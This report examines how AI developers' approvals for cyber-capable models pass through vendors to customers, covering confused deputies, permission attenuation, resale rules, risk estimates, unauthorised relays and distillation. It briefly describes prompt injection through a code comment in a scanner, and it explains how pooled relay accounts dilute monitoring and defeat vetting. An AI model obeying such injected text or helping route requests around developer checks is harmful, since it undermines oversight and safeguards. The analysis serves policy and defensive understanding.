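A security vendor's chat assistant could fail in the same way. It runs under the vendor's permission to write exploits but takes instructions from customers. If it forwards a customer's request with the vendor's key, the model treats the request as the vendor's own. Language models may be especially prone to this mistake. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever instructs them, so an AI agent with permissions tends to treat another agent's request as legitimate.

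Tymshare first tried a command that let a program "switch hats", declaring which of its two authorities it was using. OpenAI's Daybreak similarly lets a vendor's software mark which requests should get the looser safeguards. But some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two authorities, and a vendor with thousands of customers might need a separate one for each customer.

Hardy preferred a design based on capabilities, which here means tokens that both identify a thing and give permission to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the compiler would not need to check any names. In an equivalent AI product, each request would carry the customer's permission instead of the vendor's.

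Customers must be able to get more from a vendor than they could do alone, or there would be no point in buying the product. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) distinguishes what a requester may do directly from what they have the right to cause. Someone who pays through a payment gateway can't move money between banks themselves, but they have the right to cause that payment. Similarly, a hospital might have no right to operate the model with looser safeguards but every right to order a test of its own network. If it orders a test of a neighboring clinic's network and the vendor's software runs it, the software is a confused deputy. To prevent this, the vendor has to know whose systems the request concerns, which an ordinary check of the customer's identity doesn't reveal.

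### Passing on less power

Attenuation means passing on less power than one holds. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) formally defines a grant of permission as a set of permitted effects, C, and a set of obligations and conditions, O. Anyone who delegates the grant may remove effects or add conditions, but may not add effects or remove conditions. Each new grant must therefore satisfy C(new) ⊆ C(old) and O(new) ⊇ O(old).

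It follows that nobody further down the chain can have more power than the developer originally granted. The vendor's power stays within what the developer gave it, the customer's stays within the vendor's, and the same holds for every further link. Limits on power are therefore transitive even though trust isn't, and they don't require anyone to vouch for anyone else.

The theorem assumes that a checkpoint verifies every step, which can be done quickly. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a technical report on one such system, cA2A, whose builders tested it on 5,400 generated chains of delegation and measured about 0.22 milliseconds per link. But many AI products don't have these checks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that authority often passes from agent to agent without being explicitly reduced, so an agent asked only to summarise documents may also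 receive permission to change them. Among other remedies, it recommends narrowing permissions at each step and keeping a record of the chain, though it describes the agreement on these remedies as a design intuition shared by a few early sources.

Permission to use something is also separate from permission to pass it on. *RFC 2693*, which sets out the theory behind a system of digital certificates, considers leaving delegation uncontrolled, controlling it with a yes or no, and limiting how many times permission can be passed on. It chooses the yes-or-no control. Anthropic's second application, for companies that want to serve customers, is also a yes-or-no control, so approval alone doesn't limit how many times access can be passed on.

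Attenuation is harder to apply to a language model than to a file. A system can let a program read a file but not write to it. With a model, explaining malware and improving it both involve text in and text out, so a vendor usually has to narrow the product around the model, as in Anthropic's constrained products. The theorem also doesn't cover what customers do within their limits or how many customers there are.

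### An invented vendor with 5,000 customers

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a vendor gives the full capability to 5,000 customers whom nobody has screened, and that each has a 0.1% chance of seriously misusing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does so that year is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one does is about 99%.

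Now suppose that screening would remove 90% of the risk, and that a narrower product would leave only 2% of the misuse possible.

| What the vendor does | Yearly chance per customer | Average cases per year | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 5 | About 99% |
| Screens customers | 0.01% | 0.5 | About 39% |
| Sells a narrower product | 0.002% | 0.1 | About 10% |
| Does both | 0.0002% | 0.01 | About 1% |

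A 99.9% chance that a customer will behave is, for most purposes, a very good reason to trust that customer, but it isn't a good reason to trust all 5,000. The stronger argument above has the same limit, because its conclusion is about one customer at a time. For the yearly chance of any misuse to fall to 1%, each customer's chance has to be about one in 500,000. I doubt that any identity check or client reference could show that a company's risk is that low, so most of the reduction has to come from narrowing what customers can do.

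The result depends heavily on the assumed chance that an unscreened customer will misuse the model. If that chance were 0.001%, the chance of at least one case would be about 5% even with no precautions. The risk also comes from the number of customers rather than the vendor's place in the chain. A developer that approved the same 5,000 customers itself, with equally good screening, would face the same 39%.

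Real customers aren't independent, so misuse can cluster in some years. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each unscreened customer's chance of misuse is 0.01%, and in the tenth it is 0.91%, perhaps because someone has published a way around the model's remaining safeguards. The average is still 0.1%, or five cases a year. The chance of at least one case in a given year falls from 99% to about 45%, but the bad year brings about 45 cases. A vendor could easily have several quiet years and conclude that its customers are safer than they are.

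All the customers also use the same product, so one flaw can remove the limits on all of them at once. Suppose the vendor screens its customers and narrows what the product can do, but each year there is a 5% chance of a flaw that removes all the product's limits for that year. The chance of at least one case of misuse rises from 1% to about 3%, and the flaw accounts for about two-thirds of that 3%.

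The two precautions may also stop the same people. Screening might catch only clumsy attackers, whom the narrower product would have stopped anyway, and miss the skilled ones who can get past both. In the worst case, screening adds nothing and the risk stays at 10%. Turning an attacker away also doesn't always keep him out. Christianson points out that an attacker online can return under another name, and the vendor may not recognise him.

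### When the vendor knows better

The best argument for letting vendors decide is that the developer may be a worse judge. A vendor that has defended a hospital's network for years knows its staff, its systems and who can authorise a test, while the developer would have only a form and a registration number. Jøsang observes that personal experience typically carries more weight than second-hand referrals, and here the vendor has that experience. If the developer made every decision itself, it could reject good customers and accept bad ones that the vendor would have recognised.

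The standard discounting rule may also undervalue what such a vendor knows. Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, object that the rule has no natural interpretation in terms of evidence. In subjective logic, 98 good experiences and no bad ones become an opinion with a belief of 0.98 and an uncertainty of 0.02. If a vendor has had 98 good experiences with a customer, and the developer's opinion of the vendor has a belief of 0.8, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.2, the developer's discounted opinion of the customer is equivalent to only about seven good experiences. If the vendor had 998, it would be equivalent to about eight. Škorić and colleagues propose scaling the evidence itself. At a weight of 0.8, the vendor's 98 experiences would count as about 78, and 998 would count as about 798.

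The better rule depends on why the developer doubts the vendor. If the vendor's records are patchy, more of them should increase trust, as they do under the newer rule. If the vendor might be lying or might not understand the risk, a thousand favourable reports are hardly better than a hundred, and the older rule's ceiling makes sense.

*Normative trust as an equivalence relation* makes a philosophical case that trust is transitive when it functions as it should. The counterexamples are compatible with this claim because they mostly involve people who misunderstand or mislead one another. But a developer has to decide whether to trust a vendor's customers before it knows whether trust between the vendor and those customers is functioning well.

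The developer has good reason to rely on a vendor's judgement where the vendor has relevant knowledge. This favours a managed service over a gateway that knows only that a payment cleared and earns money from every customer it accepts. The developer could treat the two differently even if both passed the same vetting.

The developer could also ask the vendor to share the risk. Christianson mentions a variant called Trust*, in which each party underwrites the one it vouches for, and which really is transitive. If Bob will cover Alice's losses, she can accept Carol on his word without having any opinion of Carol. The developer would then need to know whether the vendor could pay, which is easier to check than the intentions of 5,000 customers. However, an attack on a hospital can cause harm that no payment to the developer would repair.

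## What an approved company may pass on to customers

Suppose a security vendor has a developer's approval, and one of its customers, a hospital, wants to benefit from it. The vendor could pass on four different things:

- Access lets the hospital put its own requests to the model, through a login, a key or a text box.
- A function is one fixed task, such as scanning code, that the hospital starts by pressing a button in the vendor's product.
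- Finished work is a report or repaired code from the vendor's staff, who ran the model themselves.
- Information is something the vendor learned with the model, for example that a common brand of infusion pump has a flaw.

Access gives the hospital the most control over the model, while finished work and information give it none. Less control doesn't always mean less danger. A report may include a working exploit for an unpatched flaw, and anyone who obtains the report can use the exploit without a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both base their rules mainly on control over the model.

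### OpenAI's ban and its partner programme

By default, approval for Daybreak covers only a company's own security work. OpenAI does not allow "resale, proxying, embedding, or downstream access" for customers or other outsiders, so a vendor may not, for example, forward other people's requests or build its access into a product. OpenAI already had this ban in June 2026. OpenAI's participant addendum also requires a company to get written consent before it shares or sells the capabilities behind its credentials, so it can't get around the ban by keeping its key secret and forwarding customers' requests.

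An approved company may test systems it doesn't own if it has explicit authorisation, but this doesn't cover client work, because OpenAI excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use. A bank could probably test a supplier's payment system with the supplier's permission, because the test would be for the bank's own protection. A firm that sells the same test to the bank can't rely on the permission for internal use.

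That route is a separate partner programme, which OpenAI launched in June 2026 to bring its cyber tools into other vendors' products and services, as Telecompaper's *OpenAI expands in cybersecurity market with Daybreak partner programme* reported. OpenAI widened the programme on 10 August. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), access to the model stays with the partner, who agrees the limits of each job with the customer and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. OpenAI lists identity verification, defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight as possible safeguards, depending on the work, so an outsider can't tell which of them apply to a particular product.

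The programme, now called the Daybreak Defense Network, takes two forms. In a product integration, the vendor builds the model into "bounded product workflows and curated outputs", so the customer gets a product feature. In a managed service, the customer gets finished work. OpenAI describes how 16 vendors use the models, and four of the descriptions (Proofpoint, Sophos, Tenable and Zscaler) mention human review or approval. Each description is one sentence long, so the other vendors may have people checking results too. A vendor whose scanner runs on thousands of customers' systems probably can't have its staff read every result, so the software would have to enforce the limits.

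### Anthropic's three types of offering

Anthropic separates security work into internal and external use. Internal use is a company's work on its own code, products and infrastructure, and every approved tier covers it. External use is work for customers, or a product they use. A company can apply for external use only after Anthropic has approved it for internal use, and must apply separately for each service or product. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. It treats serving customers without external-use approval as a violation of the programme's terms and grounds for removal.

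| Offering | Who directs the model | What the customer gets | October 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The vendor's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Open to applications | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | The product, within a task the vendor has set | Results, but no raw output | Expressions of interest only | Open for Defense Access, with data retention |
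| Unconstrained product | The customer, in many cases | Possibly the model's own replies | Expressions of interest only | Not yet available |

These rules have loosened quickly. In July, under Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, companies that used Claude to power products for customers could only fill in a form to express interest. In October, Anthropic opened managed services but took no applications for products, even for a scanner that customers could only trigger or configure. By early December it accepted constrained products built on Defense Access, the tier for work such as malware analysis and confirming reported flaws. It still didn't accept products built on the higher tiers, so a vendor can't yet sell a tool that uses Red Team Access to write exploits. (The help page still carries its October date, so it's unclear exactly when Anthropic made the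 change.)

Anthropic approves the offering rather than the list of customers. It asks managed service applicants how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. Product applicants must also describe who uses the product and how. An officer of the company must sign off on both types of application. Anthropic's published requirements don't include customers' names or a maximum number of customers, so a vendor with ten customers could presumably grow to a thousand without applying again. As the example of 5,000 customers showed, this growth can matter more than the quality of any one customer.

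The data retention rule partly makes up for this. An exemption lets some companies use the programme without Anthropic storing their prompts and outputs, but only for internal use. Companies must leave retention on for constrained products, so Anthropic can still look for misuse by customers it has never vetted.

### Hard cases

To classify a case, it helps to ask who directs the model, who sees its raw output and who authorised its work on the target system or code. Anthropic's categories depend on the first two questions and barely cover the third.

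| Case | Who directs the model | Who sees the raw output | Who authorises the target | Likely category at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A testing firm hands over a report | The firm's staff | The firm's staff | The client | Managed service |
| A scanner runs on code the customer chooses | The product | Nobody outside the vendor, if the design is good | The customer | Constrained product |
| The same scanner runs on someone else's code | The product | Nobody outside the vendor, if the design is good | Possibly nobody | Constrained product |
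| A customer types questions to a chat assistant | The customer | The customer | The customer, if anyone | Unconstrained product |
| A contractor tests the approved firm's own network | The contractor | The contractor | The firm | Internal use, under conditions |
| One account serves researchers and a product | Depends on the request | Depends on the request | Depends on the request | Both internal and external use |

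The testing firm is the simplest case, although its tier alone doesn't cover client work. The client can't join the programme instead, because Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. It's harder to decide what the report may include. If the tester pastes in the whole exchange with the model, the client sees raw output. But in October Anthropic gave patched code, which the model may well have written, as an example of a finished deliverable. "Raw" therefore seems to mean unreviewed rather than machine-written. On this reading, a tester may check an exploit that the model wrote and include it in the report as proof, which gives a working exploit to a client that never used the model.

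With a code scanner, the approved company writes the model's instructions, but the customer supplies the code, which the model also reads. A customer could add a comment to the code instructing the model to drop its task and do something else, which is known as prompt injection. If this works, the customer is directing the model. A settings page where customers can type their own rules would openly give them the same power.

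The vendor also has to decide what the scanner shows customers. In October, Anthropic counted a product as unconstrained if customers could see the model's responses "as written". A scanner that lists only the file, line and severity of each flaw should avoid that label, but one that prints the model's explanation word for word might not, even though a programmer probably needs that explanation to fix the code.

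OpenAI appears to let vendors' products do more offensive security work than Anthropic does. Palo Alto Networks uses Daybreak to test whether flaws are exploitable and to validate attack paths, and Cisco is testing models from both Daybreak tiers in its scanners. Anthropic would currently require a vendor to offer the more offensive parts of such work as a managed service, with the vendor's own staff using the model.

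Code that belongs to someone else is a harder case. A customer might upload source code stolen from a competitor, and a scanner would list the code's weaknesses even if it never let the customer direct the model. In October, Anthropic limited managed services to code and systems that the customer "owns or operates". The December definition leaves this phrase out, although the Usage Policy still applies in full. OpenAI requires authorisation for systems, applications, networks and data that a company doesn't own or operate.

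Ownership is an imperfect test of whether a customer should be allowed to scan code. A hospital has good reason to scan an open-source library that its software depends on, even though it doesn't own the library. It needs no one's permission, because anyone may read the code, but a flaw in the library would be just as useful for attacking every other hospital that runs it. Permission matters more for live systems, where a test can interrupt a service or expose patients' records, and it is also easier to check there. Before testing a website, a vendor can ask the customer to publish a verification code on it, which only someone who controls the site can do, but no such check exists for a folder of files that a customer uploads.

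A chat assistant fails the first two questions because the customer writes the requests and reads the replies. The vendor can still sell the assistant with ordinary safeguards, since Anthropic only restricts using its cyber programme to serve customers. The vendor could also replace the text box with a menu of fixed questions and rewrite the answers into a standard form, which might make the assistant a constrained product. OpenAI publishes no comparable category. A free text box fits poorly with its requirement that workflows be bounded and outputs curated, but a vendor would have to ask OpenAI which designs meet that requirement.

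Whether contractors may use an approved company's access depends partly on whose work they are doing. Anthropic lets an approved company add people without applying again, but for Red Team Access they must belong to the team named in the application, work on devices the company controls and have passed a background check. A freelancer using a company laptop could meet all these conditions. In its addendum, OpenAI restricts access to the company's "own personnel" but doesn't say whether that includes freelancers. For its government tier, OpenAI says explicitly that contractors may use the access only to support the approved government work. The main danger in either company's programme is that a contractor hired to test the approved company's network also uses the same login to work for his own client.

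When a vendor uses one account for both research and a product, separate workspaces or projects keep the product's traffic apart from internal use, but they don't separate out the help that staff give customers directly. Suppose a customer emails a suspicious file to the vendor's support desk, and an approved engineer analyses it in the internal workspace and emails back the answer. This is still external use, because the work was for a customer. The vendor would need approval for a managed service, and its staff might not realise it.

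### Vetting the customer instead

A vendor can also let the developer decide whether to approve a customer. Cursor, a coding tool that runs on models from several developers, does this for companies on its Enterprise plan. An administrator creates a group for the security team, accepts Anthropic's terms and applies. Anthropic reviews the application and informs the customer, and Cursor checks for the result every two hours. If Anthropic approves, the administrator can switch off the cyber safeguards on certain Claude models for members of that group.

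Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* stresses that any agreement is between the customer and Anthropic. Cursor isn't a party to it and takes on none of its obligations. Cursor also can't honour its usual promise of zero data retention for these requests, though it still does for the customer's other traffic.

This avoids the main weakness in the argument about transitive trust, because Anthropic has judged the customer itself and doesn't need Cursor to do so. Anthropic still has to trust Cursor to apply the looser setting only to the approved group, but that trust is narrower and more technical. Anthropic's direct approval of the customer also explains why Cursor's customers can write their own prompts and read the replies. If Cursor relied on an approval of its own, that access would make it an unconstrained product. For now, this is the only way a vendor with a chat assistant can give customers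 Claude with adjusted safeguards on the vendor's own platform.

The route has existed since at least June 2026, when Tech Dev Notes saved a copy of Cursor's page. The page then covered Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Cursor later added Opus 5. But Anthropic's newer tiers start with Opus 5.5, so an approved customer may have to wait until its platform supports them. A customer learned in *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on Cursor's forum, that the route was open to Enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans. Anthropic doesn't offer Specialized Access through such platforms.

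On a platform without this link, Anthropic may not be able to see who the customer is. In the GitHub discussion *github copilot organization id for Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, a commenter told a user of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, that they had no Anthropic organisation ID to enter on the application form because Anthropic saw GitHub as its customer. The answer was unofficial, but it is consistent with how Anthropic assigns approvals.

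A customer that brings its own API key to another company's software can avoid the problem by applying to Anthropic directly. This arrangement will become harder once Defense Access stops allowing API keys, because the other company's software will have to support short-lived credentials.

Vetting every customer also takes more of the developer's time than approving a product once. The extra time seems reasonable for customers who want to direct the model themselves. A vendor with thousands of customers who only press a button would gain little from making each of them apply.

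### Passing on what the model found

Anthropic at first restricted even the information that companies could pass on. The early members of Project Glasswing, who got Mythos in April 2026, worked under confidentiality agreements. Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the partners had originally asked for these agreements. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its policy in May so that members could warn others who might have the same flaws. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists other security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press among the permitted recipients. Members must still follow responsible disclosure, which means giving a product's maker time to fix a flaw before the details become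 public.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the programme had matured and that wider sharing would have the greatest defensive effect. Anthropic also faced political pressure. Quartz (2026) reports that lawmakers and others thought the limits could disadvantage smaller organisations. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks.

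The critics had a good case. A hospital that learns about a flaw in its infusion pumps can protect its patients without gaining any ability to find other flaws. A detailed warning can also help attackers by showing them where to look, but so can a warning about a flaw found by hand, and security researchers already have customs for handling that risk. A confidentiality agreement protects against it only until someone else finds the flaw.

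Anthropic now counts bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure as internal use, as long as an approved company isn't doing them for a client. A vendor's researcher who finds the pump flaw on her own initiative can therefore report it to the manufacturer under the vendor's ordinary approval. If a hospital had paid her to look, the same work would count as external use and the vendor would need a second approval, although the information and the risk are the same.

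### What vendors tell their customers

Many vendors announced during 2026 that they were in Anthropic's programme, and some described it as a benefit to customers. Whether the rules allow this depends on how the benefit reaches the customer.

Several vendors said that customers benefit through the work of the vendors' own researchers. In *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026), the users are ArmorCode's research and engineering teams. In *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, the company's researchers study how attacks work so that its product can detect them more accurately. Elisity describes its access the most carefully of the three, as limited to its own organisation and the uses it declared.

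This kind of benefit probably counts as internal use. In October, Anthropic required separate approval for running the model on a customer's code or systems, or for letting customers use something built on the model. A detection rule that a researcher wrote with Claude's help, and that runs without Claude, involves neither. It improves the customer's product without sending any customer's requests to the model with looser safeguards.

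Other vendors made broader claims. NopSec presented its acceptance as a step toward "seamless, AI-powered cybersecurity solutions" for its customers. The data security company MIND said the access would help its platform discover sensitive data and detect problems more deeply, according to TechIntelPro's *MIND Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program as First DLP Firm* (2026). If these platforms send customers' data to Claude with adjusted safeguards, they would need approval as products under the current rules.

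Neither company necessarily broke a rule. Anthropic limited earlier approvals to the uses each applicant had described, and those could have included a vendor's product. When Anthropic introduced the new tiers, it let existing members keep their old terms for the models they were already using. A vendor might therefore be allowed to use an older Claude model in its product but need a new approval before switching to Opus 5.5.

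BreachLock (2026), which sells penetration tests, announced in July that it had joined. Under the current rules, joining would cover tests of its own systems, but tests for clients would require approval as a managed service. A client that read only the announcement would have no reason to suspect that client tests need this approval.

Some vendors also present the approval as evidence of their quality. Mondoo, which sells a managed service for dealing with vulnerabilities, calls it a "useful signal" for buyers and "an independent read on how a company actually operates". Secure.com uses almost the same words. This is partly true, but an approval for internal use involves no review of what the vendor sells. A buyer would learn more by asking which of the vendor's offerings Anthropic has approved, and as what type.

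### Who gets to sell

The partner programmes put other vendors at a competitive disadvantage, because the developer chooses who may build on its least restricted models. The Stack described OpenAI's specialised August model as available only to an "inner circle". Many of the partners OpenAI named that month were already large, including three of the Big Four accounting firms, though it also named specialist testers such as NCC Group and SpecterOps.

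A vendor outside the programme can build on the public models, but its product will run into refusals that a partner's product avoids. The gap is probably widest for offensive testing. In OpenAI's test, its specialised Red model completed nearly all the advanced requests, while the public model completed almost none. An outsider can't close a gap that large with better engineering around the public model.

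It also isn't clear how a new vendor can join the program. In August, OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* described a "controlled rollout" in which vendors could register interest. OpenAI contacts those whose workflows it considers a good fit, but it doesn't publish its criteria. Many more companies are allowed to use the models than to sell products based on them. SecurityBrief Asia reports that OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak and had more than 35 enterprise products in its partner network.

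The programmes' benefit to customers is clearer. OpenAI argues that its partners' customers don't need to build and run their own specialised AI programme, which a town's water utility, for example, could hardly do. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*, points out that providers that run security for other companies also gain another option. These providers already work for many organisations that have no specialists, so they can put a new model to use there faster than the developer could by approving each organisation.

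Both developers have also started to help such organisations directly, so customers have an alternative to the partners. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for essential services. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities technical assistance and up to $1 million in free API credits. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a programme that sends engineers to work on site with defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. It also began scanning open-source projects for free, so their maintainers get the results without operating the model or buying a partner's product.

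These programmes include human help, which suggests that many defenders lack skilled people as much as they lack access. Partners can supply those people, which is a good reason to have partners but a weaker reason to have only a few, chosen by unpublished criteria.

Anthropic's approach seems fairer to small vendors in this respect. Any organisation it has approved for internal use can apply to offer a managed service, or a constrained product for defensive work, and can see in advance what Anthropic will ask. A new testing firm may still struggle to get the tier it needs. But Anthropic refuses to accept unconstrained products from any vendor, large or small, while OpenAI's partners can already sell products that their competitors can't.

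## Unauthorised resale and pooled accounts

Some companies and individuals divert the access a developer has granted them to a frontier model, meaning they let outsiders use it without the developer's permission. The main commercial form of diversion is the relay, an unauthorised service that pools accounts and forwards many customers' requests through them. Diversion is easy to confuse with three other arrangements, which differ mostly in who has agreed to them.

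| Arrangement | Has the developer agreed? | Has the account holder agreed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised resale | Yes | Yes | A cloud host bills its customers for Claude under a resale agreement |
| Ordinary account sharing | No | Yes | Two colleagues use one subscription |
| Diversion | No | Yes | An account holder lets a relay sell access to strangers |
| Credential theft | No | No | An intruder copies a hospital's API key |

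Two colleagues who share a login usually break the developer's rules, but they are only two people and the account holder knows who they are. Theft is harder to separate from diversion in practice, because a relay may mix lent accounts with stolen ones and its customers can't tell which kind they are using.

### One account, many customers

A relay issues its own keys. The customer's software sends each request to the relay's server, which forwards it under one of the pooled accounts. The developer sees that account's details and the relay's network address. Even if the developer has vetted the account holder thoroughly, it has learned nothing about the person who wrote the request.

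Pooling also spreads each customer's requests across many accounts. Suppose a relay has 1,000 customers and distributes their requests evenly over 50 accounts. If one customer sends 500 requests while planning an attack, each account carries about ten of them, mixed with requests from the other 999 customers, so a reviewer who looks at one account sees about 2% of the attacker's requests. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, says these services also spread traffic over several cloud platforms, which makes malicious activity harder to detect.

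Suspending an account doesn't help much either, because the customer never depended on that particular account. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that relay suppliers can have a replacement running within hours of a ban.

### Counting the relays

Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that researchers at the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and have since raised the count above 80,000. In the first batch, 9,456 relays used one open-source program and 1,353 used its predecessor. The relays sat on 457 hosting networks. No hosting provider had more than about 11% of them, so no single company could end the trade by cutting them off.

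These figures count servers, and one operator may run dozens. Some servers may serve only the operator's own colleagues. Willison (2026) notes in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* that two other programs popular with resellers are legitimate products for spreading requests over a set of API keys. The rise to 80,000 may also partly reflect a longer search.

Team Cymru could see how much data moved through some of the relays. In one cluster of 304 relays hosted in the United States, more than 4,000 IP addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7 over eight days in late August. Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1.

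The researchers saw no prompts or answers. They said the upload volume could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying, but they couldn't confirm any particular kind of abuse. Ordinary programming might look similar from outside, because coding assistants often send long files and the whole conversation with each request and get a short answer back. Someone copying a model would mainly want its answers, so the high ratio of uploads to downloads is weak evidence of copying.

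The latest version of the relays' main program can manage users, bill each one separately and audit prompts. A relay operator can therefore work out which customer sent which request, while the AI developer can't.

### The trade in China

Anthropic and OpenAI don't allow people to use their models in China, and most of the reporting on relays is about buyers there. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants spend their days selling access to Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

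Qian found that the buyers include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists, most of whom presumably just want a better model, as well as AI companies trying to copy American models. Some buyers repackage the access and resell it to individuals, so a request can pass through two unauthorised intermediaries before it reaches the developer. The usual price is about one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, or 70% to 90% below the official rate.

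Relay operators have several ways to profit at that price. They get access for less than the official rate, and some allegedly substitute cheaper models or inflate token counts. Several Chinese developers said that cheap access mainly serves to attract customers, and that the real profit comes from selling their prompts and the model's answers. Qian could not verify that operators do this systematically. China's Ministry of State Security has warned developers about relays for foreign models. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the warning raised fears of privacy breaches and illicit data trading.

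Unauthorised resale is usually split among account suppliers, payment handlers, relay operators and retail sellers, who mostly know only their own part of it. A developer that shuts down one relay therefore leaves the suppliers and customers in place.

Part of this supply comes from a market in rented identities. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists identity brokers among the participants and notes that the trade can exploit the people who provide biometric data. According to Qian, agents recruit some of these people in lower-income countries. Iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30 on an earlier black market for accounts with the identity project Worldcoin.

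A rented identity defeats vetting because the check can correctly confirm that a real person with a valid document opened the account, even though someone else uses it. The verified person may also suffer later, because a buyer can reuse the same data to open fraudulent financial accounts in their name.

### Distillation through pooled accounts

Developers' most detailed complaints about pooled accounts concern distillation, which is training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Developers distil their own models but forbid customers from using the technique to build competing ones.

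In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported. Anthropic said a single proxy network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI made similar accusations.

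In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). According to the newsletter globeinteldesk, Anthropic told the US Senate in a letter that the attack involved more than 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

That comes to about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send more. The real traffic was probably less evenly spread, but the average shows how a very large operation can consist of accounts that each look ordinary. A developer would have to recognise that the accounts belong together, which is a different task from vetting each one.

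The US government has backed the developers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

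The routes the agencies list in the advisory include relays, the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, premium subscriptions shared by teams of programmers, and third-party aggregators that automatically obscure information about users. Cloud providers and aggregators often have the developer's permission to sell access. If an authorised gateway removes everything that distinguishes its users, the developer can't tell them apart, just as with a relay, even though the gateway has broken no rule.

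Among other measures, the agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the copied data is less useful. This is risky when one account serves many people. A developer that can't tell a relay's customers apart would also give worse answers to a student using the same account, and the student would have no way of knowing why.

### What relay customers receive

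A relay's customers also have to trust an operator they can't check. Connections to and from a relay are normally encrypted, but the relay decrypts each request before sending it on, so the operator can read it, change it, or send it to a different model. Reading alone is serious for security work, because a defender who asks a model about an unpatched flaw in a hospital's network also reveals the flaw to the relay's operator.

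Two groups of researchers have bought access from such services and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. The first study, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), started from the code behind academic papers and found 17 unofficial services, which 187 papers had used. Individuals without verifiable identities ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

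The researchers tested eight models at each of three popular services, 24 combinations in all. They identified the models by fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version. On test services the researchers had built, the method wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a dishonest one 5% of the time.

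Some of the mismatches look like fraud. Two services sold GPT-5 but gave answers that most resembled GLM-4, a much smaller open model. But in four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A dishonest seller has little reason to make that substitution, so some mismatches may come from careless routing or errors in the test.

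The largest fall in quality is also hard to explain by model substitution. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through the three services, yet the fingerprint test identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The services may have changed its settings or instructions, or swapped models for only some requests. Safety behaviour also varied, with Gemini 2.5 Flash giving less harmful answers to several kinds of attack through these services and GPT-5-mini giving more harmful answers to some attacks through one of them.

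Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and more sellers in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They bought access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both from 20 services. They use "relay" for any third party that forwards requests, so some of the 20 may have been authorised. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the real model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. They then asked each question five times through the service and through the official API.

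| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers from services cheaper than the official API | 7 of 10 differed enough to flag for at least one model |
| Answers from services at the same or a higher price | 2 of 10 differed enough to flag |
| Flags in a second round, 11 to 18 days later | 6 services flagged both times; 7 of 35 pairs of service and model gained or lost a flag |
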